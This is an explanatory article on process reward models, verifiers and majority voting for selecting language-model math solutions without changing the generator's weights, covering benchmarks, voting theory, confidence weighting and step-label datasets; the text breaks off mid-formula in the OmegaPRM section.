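# Process reward models and step-level checking: improving a language model's reasoning without changing its weights

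## Background: sampled solutions, verifiers and fixed weights

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, such as a line of algebra. Developers use it mainly to check the work of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The language model writes several solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores their steps, and a short program returns the solution with the best scores. This process doesn't change the language model's weights, but the selected answers can be much better than those it gives in a single try.

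Similar techniques take a vote among the answers, steer the writing while it is under way, or pass hard questions to a stronger model. They are commonly called test-time scaling, which *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) defines as giving a language model extra computation while it answers, "without modifying the model weights". The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

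### How a language model writes a solution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far (the problem and whatever it has already written) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs on the same problem can therefore draw different tokens at any point, and each then continues from its own text. For example, one run may start by counting items while another sets up an equation.

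A setting called the temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the program draws tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 64% and 36% at T = 0.7, and the first token's probability approaches 100% as T approaches 0.

A model can answer straight away or first write intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. These steps can help because every token already in the text is part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written "3 × 12 = 36", for example, it can use the 36 without working it out again.

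Early evidence on whether writing out steps improves accuracy was mixed. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion weights on school word problems. It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. But Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that writing steps first lowered accuracy on much harder competition problems. Partial solutions written by people did help their models, so the problem was probably the quality of the steps the models wrote themselves.

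A longer chain of steps is also more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and any error spoils the answer, it solves a two-step problem about 90% of the time and an eight-step problem only 66% of the time. Real errors are not independent, as this calculation assumes, but the 2021 model had a similar problem. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that such models had "no mechanism to correct their own errors", and that solutions that went off course soon became unrecoverable.

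### Generators, verifiers and steps

The generator is the language model that writes the solutions. A step is one unit of a solution, usually a line or a paragraph, that a reader could judge separately. A verifier is anything that judges a solution or a step, such as a trained scoring model, a general language model instructed to grade, or a formal proof checker.

Lena buys 2 bags with 2 apples in each, and then 5 loose apples. How many apples does she have? A generator might produce these three solutions to this problem.

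| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 bags × 2 apples = 4 apples | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 |
| B | 2 bags + 2 apples = 4 apples | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 |
| C | 2 bags × 2 apples = 4 apples | 4 + 5 = 10 | 10 |

Every step of Solution A is correct. Solution B wrongly adds bags to apples and reaches the right answer, 9, only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. With 3 bags, the same method would give 10 apples instead of 11. Solution C sets the problem up correctly but makes a mistake in the last addition.

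An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that gives one score to the whole solution and is trained only on whether the final answer is right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that maps a problem p and a full solution τ to a score r between 0 and 1. The training loss is −log r when the answer is right and −log(1 − r) when it is wrong, so for a score of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1 if the answer is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. Training therefore treats A and B as equally good examples and C as a bad one.

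A PRM gives a separate score to each step τᵢ, given the problem and the steps before it. A perfect PRM would pass both steps of A and flag the first step of B and the second step of C. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), the results page of a company that tests models, reproduces a model's solution to a trigonometry problem that makes the same kind of error. The solution rewrites the expression correctly but then adds 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031 to get about 8 instead of about 9, so its final answer is 11 instead of 12. A PRM can flag the addition as the faulty step, whereas an ORM can at best give the whole solution a low score.

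The simplest way to use either kind of verifier is best-of-N, which samples N solutions and returns the one with the highest score. It can succeed only if at least one of the N solutions is right. The share of problems for which this holds, called coverage or pass@N, is the highest accuracy that any method can reach if it only selects among finished solutions. If a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance stays at zero if the generator never solves the problem, but reaches 89% with ten samples if it solves the problem one time in five.

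Coverage on a hard test set therefore tends to level off. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Pass@N rose more and more slowly and seemed to stop below 50%. Adding the runs of many other models brought the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. Newer models have since scored far higher on FrontierMath, solving problems that repeated sampling from the older models had not.

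Coverage normally counts final answers, so Solution B would count as a success. The ceiling is lower for sound solutions than for right answers, but we can't tell how much lower from the answers alone.

### What stays fixed and what does not

When researchers say that a method improves reasoning "without updating base weights", they mean the generator's weights; the verifier may still be trained. In a survey, Venktesh V and colleagues list 42 approaches to verification, most of which involve training a model as the verifier, often on large numbers of labelled solutions or steps. A developer can instead use an existing language model as the judge, but according to the survey, such judges often do worse on reasoning tests than specially trained models.

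"Without changing its weights" refers only to the generator, and developers may still train the verifier. In many systems, they make the verifier by further training a copy of the generator, leaving the original unchanged. The improvement depends on using the two together, so without the verifier, a user gets only the quality of the generator's single attempts.

The term test-time scaling sometimes includes methods that change a model's weights. Venktesh V and colleagues, for example, count methods that train a small model on a larger one's reasoning. Reward models also have uses beyond selecting solutions. Liu and colleagues describe how developers use them to filter training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike best-of-N, both uses change the generator's weights.

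### Trained verifiers for word problems

Pairing a generator with a trained verifier became prominent with experiments by Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. They first trained a generator on 7,500 word problems with worked solutions, making only two passes over the data. More passes kept improving its single best guess, but its solutions became too alike, and coverage over 100 samples fell. Then they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the mark. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions at a temperature of 0.7, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

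With the full training set, a generator with 6 billion weights and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a generator with 175 billion weights that gave a single answer. The authors estimated that the verifier helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. However, if computation is proportional to model size, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the two small models takes about seven times as much computation per question as one answer from the large model. With few training problems, the verifier did not help. The authors attributed this to overfitting, in which the verifier fitted the right answers faster than it learned general features of good reasoning.

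The verifier in this work was an ORM because it learned only from final answers, although it resembled a PRM in giving a score after every token. Each score predicted whether the solution would reach the correct answer. This token-by-token verifier outperformed one that scored only the finished solution, perhaps because the extra predictions made it harder to rely on memorised answers.

Two other results in the paper bear on how far to trust such a verifier. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. According to the paper, this may mean that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues. Accuracy rose with the number of samples only up to about 400 and then began to fall, because a wider search is more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among a few of the top-ranked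 solutions helped somewhat.

Cobbe and colleagues knew that marking solutions by their final answers would let through those with flawed reasoning, like Solution B. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 trained verifiers, called process reward models (PRMs), on judgments of individual steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early work used PRMs mostly to rank finished solutions, and only later to guide the generator while it was still writing a solution.

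### GSM8K and MATH

Much of the early evidence comes from two math datasets. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their paper, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with a worked solution for each.

Both sets were hard in 2021. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. They extrapolated from model size that a score of 40% would take about 10^35 weights, which was infeasible, and called for new methods. The best models now solve nearly all the problems in both sets. Vals AI recorded 96.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a 500-problem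 sample of MATH in January 2026 and no longer runs the test on new models. On GSM8K, the third-party leaderboard CodeSOTA listed several models at 99% or above by April 2026.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than noise. By its index, 29 of 60 common language-model tests show high or very high saturation. A verifier that lifts a weak generator from 20% to 50% on GSM8K may be very good, but it can add at most one percentage point to a generator that already scores 99%. Researchers working with smaller models still use both sets, for example in *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (November 2026).

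When models score near the ceiling, mistakes in the test itself start to matter. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious errors. A later revision, GSM8K-Platinum, removed ambiguous or faulty problems and kept 1,209 of the 1,319 in the test set, a cut of about 8%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, but that rate covers only the fifty questions that a statistical filter had flagged as suspicious in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). An expert judged 21 of those fifty invalid, which is little evidence about the other 1,269.

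A more basic limit is that both tests compare only the final answer with a key, so a method that picked Solution B every time would earn full marks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that they do not check whether a model reached the answer for the right reasons.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what people now call reasoning models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Before answering, such a model writes one long chain of thought in which it tries an approach, checks it, and starts again if it fails. Developers train models to do this through reinforcement learning. According to Stanford HAI, R1's training compared groups of the model's own outputs against fixed rules, with no separate critic model. The improvement therefore comes from changes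 to the generator's weights, and the 2021 remark that language models cannot correct their own errors no longer holds.

Vals AI's leaderboard lists some models both with and without long reasoning, which gives a sense of the size of the effect. On the MATH sample, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.6% with long reasoning and 76.8% without it. The gap was much smaller for the later Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 95.4% with long reasoning and 93.0% without it.

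An outside checker helps less when the generator has already caught many of its own mistakes. A long chain may contain wrong steps that the model later corrects, so a wrong step is no longer a sure sign of a bad solution. It is also less clear where one step ends and the next begins. R1 wrote more than 26,000 characters on one MATH problem.

Scorers that work well on the older style of solution may also misjudge the new one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a judge model could estimate other models' capability from their correct solutions alone. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. This task differs considerably from scoring steps, so the result is only indirect evidence about PRMs, but it shows that a judge can fail when the style of the solutions changes. Reasoning models still sample their tokens,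 so two long chains on the same problem can end in different answers, and a way to choose between them is still needed.

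## Voting over sampled answers

The simplest way to choose among sampled solutions uses no verifier. A program reads the final answer of each solution and returns the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, named this method self-consistency. Many later papers call it majority voting, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half of them. The procedure is short:

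1. Sample m solutions to the problem at a temperature above zero, so that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer aᵢ from each solution. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues prompted the generator to finish with "The answer is" and took the first number after it.
3. Return the answer with the most votes, â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if solution i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise.

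In the example of Lena's apples, Solutions A and B vote for 9 and Solution C votes for 10, so the program returns 9.

The method relies on different lines of correct reasoning ending in the same answer, while mistaken ones end in different answers. In one of the paper's examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The generator's single best guess was 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes: one subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

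Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per problem and compared the vote with a single solution generated by always choosing the most probable token. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 56.5% to 74.4%. A version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, but the much weaker UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually produced most of the gain.

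Voting still helps smaller models on harder problems. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) voted over 50 samples per problem from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, which raised its score on a 500-problem sample of MATH from 63.3% to 77.7%. Voting can require a lot of extra computation, though. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, but took 511 extra solutions per problem and 100 million extra tokens.

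### What the vote converges to

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the generator gives that answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proved that the vote therefore settles on the generator's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose a generator gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. If the program breaks ties at random, a vote among three samples is right 45% of the time, and a vote among five is right 51% of the time. With 100 samples, the vote is right about 99% of the time, even though most individual solutions are wrong.

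Now suppose that the generator still gives the right answer 40% of the time, but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and another the remaining 10%. As samples are added, the vote's accuracy falls towards zero, from about 39% with five samples to 14% with 100 and 2% with 400. Coverage rises towards 100%, however, and ten samples already include the right answer at least once 99.4% of the time.

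Dufour and colleagues give a bound on how quickly the vote settles. Let A be the number of possible answers, K the number of samples, and g the lead, which is the probability of the most frequent answer minus that of the runner-up. The vote returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) · exp(−K g²/2).

The proof compares the most frequent answer with one rival at a time. Each sample changes the answer's lead over that rival by +1, −1 or 0 votes, and the average change is at least g. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, bounds the chance of having no lead after K samples by exp(−K g²/2). Summing this over the A − 1 rivals gives the bound.

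If 40% of samples give the right answer and three wrong answers get 20% each, then A = 4 and g = 0.2. For K = 100 the exponential is exp(−2), or about 0.135, and the bound is 1 − 3 × 0.135, or 59%. For K = 400 it is exp(−8), and the bound is 99.9%. The bound is loose, since the true figure for 100 samples is about 99%. Below 55 samples it is negative and therefore uninformative. Halving the lead means taking four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

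When the model's most frequent answer is wrong, the same formula gives a minimum probability that voting returns it. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most frequent answer.

As more answers are sampled, the accuracy of voting over a test set levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling and argue that the vote has usually settled within a few dozen samples. Accuracy can fall after that, because problems with a clear right answer have already settled and extra samples keep lowering accuracy on problems where a wrong answer is only slightly more common than the right one.

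### Hard questions and shared mistakes

How often a wrong answer gets the most votes depends on the generator and the test. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered every question 64 times. A vote over the 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and on 65.7% for Llama.

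Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise because a question that a model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60. On most of the questions where voting lowered accuracy, a single sample would probably have been wrong too. But some losses were large, up to 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. The Qwen result is stronger evidence because Llama's single-sample score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

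Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the share of samples that agreed, which suggested using low agreement as a warning that the voted answer might be wrong. On GPQA Diamond, however, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When at least 75% of samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, on the questions where its samples agreed least.

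Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepted the leading answer if at least six of eight samples agreed and otherwise took the full vote of 64. The rule used about a third fewer samples, but it didn't avoid the bad votes, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the full vote for both models.

Another possible warning is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. High entropy should mean that the model is unsure. Bahuguna averaged entropy over solutions of about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average mostly reflected ordinary wording. Using this average to decide when to vote did not help.

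Looking only at the answer token did not help either. Even in samples that disagreed with the leading answer, the model was nearly certain of the answer it gave, typically favoring it over the next-best option by more than 700 million to one. Right answers came with slightly more confidence across different questions, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison that matters for a vote.

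These experiments leave out reasoning models, which make fewer mistakes but tend to repeat them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion weights, each with its long-reasoning mode on and off. The weights were the same in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results.

Althoubi measured the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If a model's four wrong samples are 10, 10, 10 and 12, three of the six possible pairs match, so the index is 0.5. Long reasoning raised the index in all ten combinations of model size and test, though many of the individual differences could be noise. On the MATH sample, for example, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. The index also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could make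 using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors.

On the MATH sample, a vote among eight sampled answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and other models. Two effects of long reasoning roughly cancelled. It made mistakes more likely to repeat, and repeated mistakes are harder to outvote than scattered ones, but it also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Voting may help reasoning models less on the hardest problems, though the evidence is weak. When only a minority of samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

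### Stopping early

Many votes have a clear winner long before the last sample. If the limit is 40 samples, and 20 of the first 24 give one answer while 3 give the runner-up, the remaining 16 cannot change the result. Adaptive stopping ends the vote even earlier, once a change has become unlikely. Adaptive-Consistency estimates after each sample whether the leading answer will stay ahead. Early-stopping self-consistency draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree.

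*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with plain voting on hard mathematics and science tests. On AIME 2025, where the model Nemotron3-30B gets 90% of problems right in a single try, Adaptive-Consistency achieved 99% of the gain from voting with about a fifth of the tokens. It did less well where the samples disagreed more, and in 2 of 12 combinations of model and test it never reached 99%. Waiting for a whole batch to agree saved less, because samples for hard problems rarely all agree.

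Early stopping makes voting cheaper but aims at the same winner. It cannot rescue a problem on which a wrong answer leads.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Weighted voting counts some solutions more than others, which can change the winner. A trained verifier can supply the weights, but using the generator's own token probabilities takes almost no extra computation. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's votes by the average probability of the solution's tokens and got 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as the 74.4% from a plain vote.

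DeepConf, the method that Fu and colleagues proposed, looks for stretches of a solution where the generator was unsure. At each position in the text, it takes the k most probable tokens and computes a confidence

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log P(j),

where P(j) is the probability of token j. This number is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the others then have very small probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give C = 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give C = 0.7.

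An average over the whole solution can hide a short stretch of low confidence. DeepConf therefore averages C over windows of one or two thousand tokens and scores the solution by its least confident windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. It weights each vote by this score and can also discard low-scoring solutions, keeping either the top 90% or the top 10%.

The same scores can save tokens. DeepConf first completes 16 solutions and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then abandons any later solution whose confidence falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer holds a large enough share of the weighted vote. Fu and colleagues report that the method used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than completing every solution.

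Their most prominent accuracy result is for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025. With 512 samples, a plain vote scored 97.0%, and keeping only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings raised this to 99.9%. That gain is less than one problem out of 30. The same setting lowered the model's score from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT 2025, which also has 30 problems. For DeepSeek-8B, a smaller model, it raised the HMMT score from 69.6% to 83.9%. Across 14 combinations of model and test, the setting raised accuracy in 11, twice by only 0.1 points, and lowered it in three.

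Nearly all of the improvement came from discarding solutions. When Fu and colleagues kept every solution and weighted the votes by average confidence, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the plain vote's in all 14 cases.

Althoubi's larger comparison also found almost no benefit from weighting. It covered 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode separately) and five tests. Weighting was not significantly better than plain voting in any of them after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Even if the plain vote had been wrong every time they differed, weighting would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

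Confidence relates to correctness differently across models, and even across modes of the same model. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer token was associated with right answers when long reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A rule for weighting votes by confidence that works in one mode could therefore do harm in the other.

Althoubi used only eight samples per problem and did not test discarding solutions, so the study does not contradict DeepConf's best results. Other work has tested discarding with more samples and mostly found small effects:

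- *Adapter Thickets* (2026) used 160 votes and a simpler confidence score. Discarding solutions added about 0.5 points in three of four groups of samples. It added nothing for a model after full reinforcement learning, whose errors were the most alike.
- *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepConf-style scores barely changed the vote with 128 samples, except when it kept only the top 10%. That leaves about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiments, so the paper does not treat its result as evidence against the idea itself.
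- *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tried DeepConf with ten samples on tasks in which a model operates websites. The success rate was 43.8%, compared with 43.2% for plain voting.

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a more favourable result from weighting votes by how confidence changes during a solution. Its method discards nothing and improves on plain voting by an average of 5.4%. Althoubi did not test this signal, so both results could hold, but the gain is far larger than those in the other comparisons and needs an independent check. For now, plain voting is a sensible default with few samples. With hundreds of samples, discarding low-confidence solutions is worth trying if developers can test it on their model.

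### Prefix consistency

Iwase and colleagues propose weighting answers without token probabilities. They cut each solution after 75% of its tokens, have the generator write the ending again, and check whether it gives the same answer. An answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1, and one that appears only once gets a smaller weight, 1/8 in the strongest version.

Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four tests. For example, with GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, 66% of right answers reappeared, compared with 22% of wrong ones.

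This difference can reverse a losing vote. Suppose that a problem has one right and one wrong answer, and that the generator gives the right one with probability π. If the new ending changes the answer, both answers get the same small weight and cancel out. Only repeated answers matter, so with enough samples the right answer wins if

π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W,

where r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. At rates of 66% and 22%, the right answer wins whenever π is above about 25%, whereas a plain vote needs more than 50%. The smallest difference that Iwase and colleagues measured, 45.0% against 37.5%, only lowers the requirement to about 45%.

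These rates are averages over many problems. On harder problems, right answers came back less often, while the rate for wrong answers changed little. Right answers still came back more often than wrong ones, but the gap was smaller, so the method has a weaker signal on the problems where plain voting most needs improvement.

Prefix consistency typically reached 99% of the gain from plain voting with far fewer tokens (a median of 4.6 times fewer and at most 21 times fewer), even counting those for the rewritten endings. In 15 of the 20 combinations, it was also better than DeepConf and other confidence scores at telling right solutions from wrong ones. For Ministral3-14B, DeepConf's scores tended to rank wrong solutions above right ones on all four tests. Prefix consistency did worse than plain voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where the model was already so accurate that there was little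 to gain. These results come from the method's inventors, and Althoubi's 280 combinations did not include prefix consistency.

### Limits of comparing answers

Every kind of voting needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for option letters and usually manageable for numbers, although the same number can be written in different ways. Suppose a generator writes the right answer as "1/2" in 25% of its solutions and as "0.5" in 20%, and gives one wrong answer in 35%. A program that compares the text returns the wrong answer, while one that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal returns the right one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows more generally that merging equivalent answers can turn a failing vote into a successful one.

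Proofs, essays and long programs are much harder to match, since two good ones may share hardly a line. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to such texts if there were a good measure of whether two of them agree. But that measure would have to compare their meanings, and its mistakes would affect the vote.

Voting also counts only the final answers, not the steps that led to them. In the apple problem, Solution B wrongly adds bags to apples but counts as much towards 9 as the correct Solution A. Wang and colleagues noticed a similar case when they asked PaLM whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One solution correctly answered no but cited inaccurate population figures. Even a unanimous vote does not show that any particular solution is sound, so a user who needs correct working as well as a correct answer still has to check the steps.

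## Where labels for individual steps come from

A PRM has to learn from steps already labeled right or wrong. An ORM's labels come from checking final answers against an answer key, but no such key exists for steps, because a problem can have many valid solutions and a generator can word each one differently.

Most datasets label a solution only as far as its first wrong step, so the labels amount to a single number, the position of that step. For Solution B to the apple problem, the number is 1. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that this takes little more work than judging a whole solution, because anyone who does that without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. Steps after an error are also hard to judge. The second step of Solution B, 4 + 5 = 9, is correct arithmetic, but the 4 came from a wrong method.

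### Human labels

The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected at OpenAI. A generator based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, one step per line, and labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and all remaining steps were negative. A line that only repeated a number from the problem would therefore be neutral, while a true statement could be negative if it skipped too much working to be easy to check. The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong.

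Labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify for the main part of the project, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers kept adding hidden test problems and removed labellers whose work got worse.

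At first, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were wrong. This was slow, partly because many solutions contained long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. Only about 5% of the dataset comes from this phase. For the rest, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative.

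In each of ten rounds, the researchers scored new solutions with their current best PRM, showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, and retrained the PRM on all the labels so far. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the PRM missed, so labelling it should improve the PRM more than labelling an obvious blunder. Only 13% of the solutions labelled in these rounds ended in the right answer, although 74% of the individual steps were correct.

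Lightman and colleagues estimate that labelling mostly convincing wrong solutions is about 2.6 times more data-efficient than labelling solutions chosen at random. This figure comes from a simulation in which their large PRM replaced the human labellers. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected mostly convincing wrong ones for the large PRM to label. They then compared how quickly accuracy rose with the amount of data under each selection method. When they also retrained the small PRM between rounds, as they had in the real project, training became unstable and the results were no better. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide to how much human work the method saved.

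The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing the test questions and unfinished work left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems included 4,500 from the MATH test set, so the researchers kept only the other 500 for testing. Many later papers use these 500, often calling them MATH500.

Human labelling was too expensive for the researchers to use in testing their design choices. The labels cover only one model's solutions to one kind of problem, and they contain errors. A labeller could qualify while disagreeing with the researchers on up to a quarter of the test questions.

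### Monte Carlo labels

A cheaper approach is to judge a step by what happens after it. Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in December 2023, gives a language model the problem and the solution up to the step being judged, then has it finish the solution several times. A program checks the final answers against the answer key. The step labels come from these completions, although the 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues describes Math-Shepherd as checking steps with symbolic tools.

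Suppose 3 of 8 completions from a step reach the right answer. The soft label is the share that succeeded, 0.375. The hard label is 1, because at least one completion succeeded. If none had, both labels would be 0.

These labels estimate the value of a partial solution, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from it. This can differ from whether the latest step is correct. On a hard problem, the model that writes the completions may fail even after a correct step. If it succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight completions fail and the correct step gets a hard label of 0. The model can also recover from a wrong step. If it does so 10% of the time, the wrong step has a 57% chance of getting a hard label of 1.

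*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a repair, in which the sixth step of a solution contained an obvious error but the model corrected it and reached the right answer. Sun, Du and colleagues also examined 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some steps people had marked wrong still led to at least one correct completion.

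One proposed rule compares the chance of success after a step with the chance of success from the bare problem, and counts the step as correct if the first is more than half the second. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch but only 20% of the time after a certain step, the ratio is 0.25 and the step counts as wrong, although the usual hard label would probably be 1 (correct). On a harder problem, a success rate of 5% from scratch and 4% after the step gives a ratio of 0.8, so the step counts as correct. The rule adjusts for the problem's difficulty, but it can still count a wrong step as correct if a strong model easily repairs the mistake.

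Sun and colleagues used this rule to label 50,000 steps. Given 128 Gemma2-2B solutions to each MATH500 problem, a PRM trained on these labels selected the right answer for 38.0% of problems, compared with 35.8% for one trained on PRM800K and 34.6% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's data. The test measured only final answers, so it does not show that the PRM was better at finding wrong steps.

### Searching for the first error

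Completing a solution from every step takes a lot of computation. With 8 completions per step, a 16-step solution needs 128 completions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce this with OmegaPRM, a method that looks for the first error by binary search:

1. Take a solution with a wrong final answer and sample completions from its midpoint.
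2. If any completion succeeds, assume that the first half is correct and search the second half. If none succeeds, search the first half.
3. Keep halving the remaining part until it is short enough to count as one step.

Suppose an eight-step solution goes wrong at step 7. Some completions from step 4 succeed, so the search moves to step 6. Some also succeed from there, so it moves to step 7, where all of them fail. With eight completions per check, finding the error takes 24 completions, compared with 64 if every step were checked. In general, the number of completions grows with k log M instead of kM, where k is the number per check and M is the number of steps.

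Binary search assumes that at least one completion succeeds from every correct partial solution and that none succeeds after an error. If the error is at step 3 but one completion from step 4 corrects it, the search discards the first half, marks steps 3 and 4 as correct and looks for an error further on. It never returns to those steps, so it misses a mistake that checking every step might have caught.

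To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues first had the model try each problem 32 times and dropped any that it solved every time or not at all. The model is more likely to recover from wrong steps on very easy problems, and it may fail even after correct steps on very hard ones.

OmegaPRM also stores its completions in a tree, so that later searches can start from them. It prefers completions with wrong answers that started from promising partial solutions, for much the same reason that OpenAI showed its labellers convincing wrong solutions. The preference for a completion r from a partial solution s is

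Q = α^(1 − MC(s)) · β^(len(r)/L),

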